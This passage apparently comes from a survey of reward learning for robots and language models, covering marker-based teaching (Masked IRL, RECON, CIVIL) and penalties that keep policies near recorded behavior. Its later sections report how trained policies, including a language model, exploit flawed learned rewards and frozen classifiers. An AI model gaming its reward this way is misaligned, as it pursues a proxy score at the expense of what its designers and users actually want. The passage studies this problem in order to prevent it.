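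The researchers measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two new runs. By this measure, a reward model given the instruction but no marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. They also used the learned rewards to choose among runs recorded on a real arm. With perfect marks, the gap in true reward between the chosen run and the best one was 59% smaller than without marks, and with marks from the language model it was 45% smaller.

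People often leave out part of what they mean, as in the instruction "stay away". The language model therefore also receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and infers from the difference what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. Of the inputs it marked as relevant, 53% were actually relevant when the instructions were vague, 71% after the model clarified them, and 79% when the instructions were clear from the start.

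**Beacons on the objects.** Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, in *RECON*, let the teacher mark objects physically. Before demonstrating, the teacher attaches small radio trackers, similar to Apple AirTags, to the things that matter. A network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, φ, and training minimizes

$$-\log \pi(u \mid x, \phi) - \log h(b \mid \phi)$$

where u is the teacher's action, x is the position of the arm and b is the beacon reading. The first term trains the policy π to copy the teacher. The second trains a network h to recover the beacon reading from φ, which forces φ to contain the marked object's position. After training, the beacons come off and the robot relies on the camera.

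In the test on a real arm, the robot had to put toast on a blue plate while a red bowl stood somewhere on the table. After four demonstrations, the robot trained without beacons had linked its actions to both the plate and the bowl, and it failed when the bowl moved. With beacons, it learned to ignore the bowl. This worked best when the teacher also spent four seconds moving the bowl around while the beacon stayed by the plate. That recording provides counterexamples to any link between the bowl's position and the beacon reading, because only the bowl's position changes.

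Teaching with beacons took about 75 seconds, including the time to attach them and move the bowl. Four ordinary demonstrations took 66 seconds, but without beacons the robot needed more than six demonstrations, or over 100 seconds, to do as well. The results are averages over only three training runs, and the teacher was an expert.

In a simulation where the robot had to avoid a red object, putting beacons on a randomly chosen object produced worse policies than using no beacons. Beacons on a neighboring object still helped, perhaps because all the objects moved together in a circle, so the neighbor's position was a good predictor of the red one's. Moderate noise in the readings did little damage.

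RECON trains a policy rather than a reward, but its second loss term doesn't depend on the policy, so a reward network could use it in the same way. A bigger limitation is that a beacon marks an object, not a property. A beacon on the large red box would direct the network to the box without indicating whether its size or color matters.

Spoken explanations can fill that gap. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues) combines markers with remarks such as "pick up the cup". In its example, a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations, so a robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl and fail when the bowl is gone. In a user study that allowed equal teaching time for each method, robots trained with markers and explanations did the task better than robots trained on demonstrations alone. CIVIL also trains a policy rather than a reward, so researchers have yet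 to show how much markers would improve a learned reward.

### Why staying close to the recordings is only a partial remedy

If a wrong feature always appears with the right one in the demonstrations, larger networks and more data of the same kind don't help tell them apart, and neither reliably fixed the problem on Tien and colleagues' tasks. Another approach is to accept that the reward is wrong outside the situations in the demonstrations and discourage the policy from leaving them.

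Tien and colleagues tried this too. They froze the classifier that estimates the KL divergence between the recordings and a policy's steps, and subtracted its estimate, multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, from the reward. At every setting, the policies did worse than without the penalty.

Their explanation is that the penalty gave the policy a second learned score to exploit. The classifier had trained only on recorded steps and steps from one earlier policy. A new policy can find steps unlike either that have a high learned reward and that the classifier mistakes for recorded ones. The classifier never trains again, so this mistake goes uncorrected.

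That explanation applies to a frozen classifier, and other versions of the penalty have worked. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalize a policy for visiting different states and actions than a trusted base policy does. They estimate the difference with a classifier that keeps training as the policy changes, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. The penalty prevented the policy from exploiting a flawed reward in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood sugar management, and in training a language model. In each case it also raised the true reward above the base policy's.

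They also argue for measuring distance with the χ² divergence instead. In the earlier example, a KL penalty did not stop training from making a 1-in-10,000 bad outcome almost universal. A policy that produces this outcome in 99% of its runs has a KL divergence of only about 9 from the starting policy, so the outcome's extra reward, 14 times the penalty strength, exceeds the penalty. The same policy's χ² divergence is about 9,800. With a χ² penalty of the same strength, the best policy produces the bad outcome in only about 8 of 10,000 runs.

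Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much this kind of training improves the true reward. The bound depends on how well the learned and true rewards correlate on the base policy's behavior. Their traffic reward was written by hand, and a misidentified reward learned from images may have different flaws.

Two other studies estimate how familiar a step or an output is without training a classifier on examples of bad behavior. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a model to imitate the recorded behavior and adds the logarithm of its probability for each action to the reward, which penalizes rare actions more. Removing parts of the method one at a time confirmed that this term helped.

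*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that generate many answers and return the one with the highest learned reward. A network trains on typical answers, and its error on a new answer shows how unusual that answer is. Subtracting this error from the reward reduced exploitation of flawed rewards. The penalty only helps choose among finished answers and no policy trains against it, so there is less pressure to find its weak points than in the trial by Tien and colleagues.

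However, keeping a policy near its starting point does not by itself make a learning method cautious enough. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor and rarely recorded choice can lead many methods of learning from preferences to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good choices well. The affected methods include some designed to keep the policy near its starting point.

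This kind of penalty also leaves the reward unchanged. It would probably help in Feeding, because a spoon behind the patient's head is unlike anything in the recordings. It would help less in the drawer task of Luo and colleagues, where the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer sometimes. When the arm faces a large blue box beside a small red one, both choices are unfamiliar, so the penalty does little to favor either and the reward for redness can still determine which one the arm chooses.
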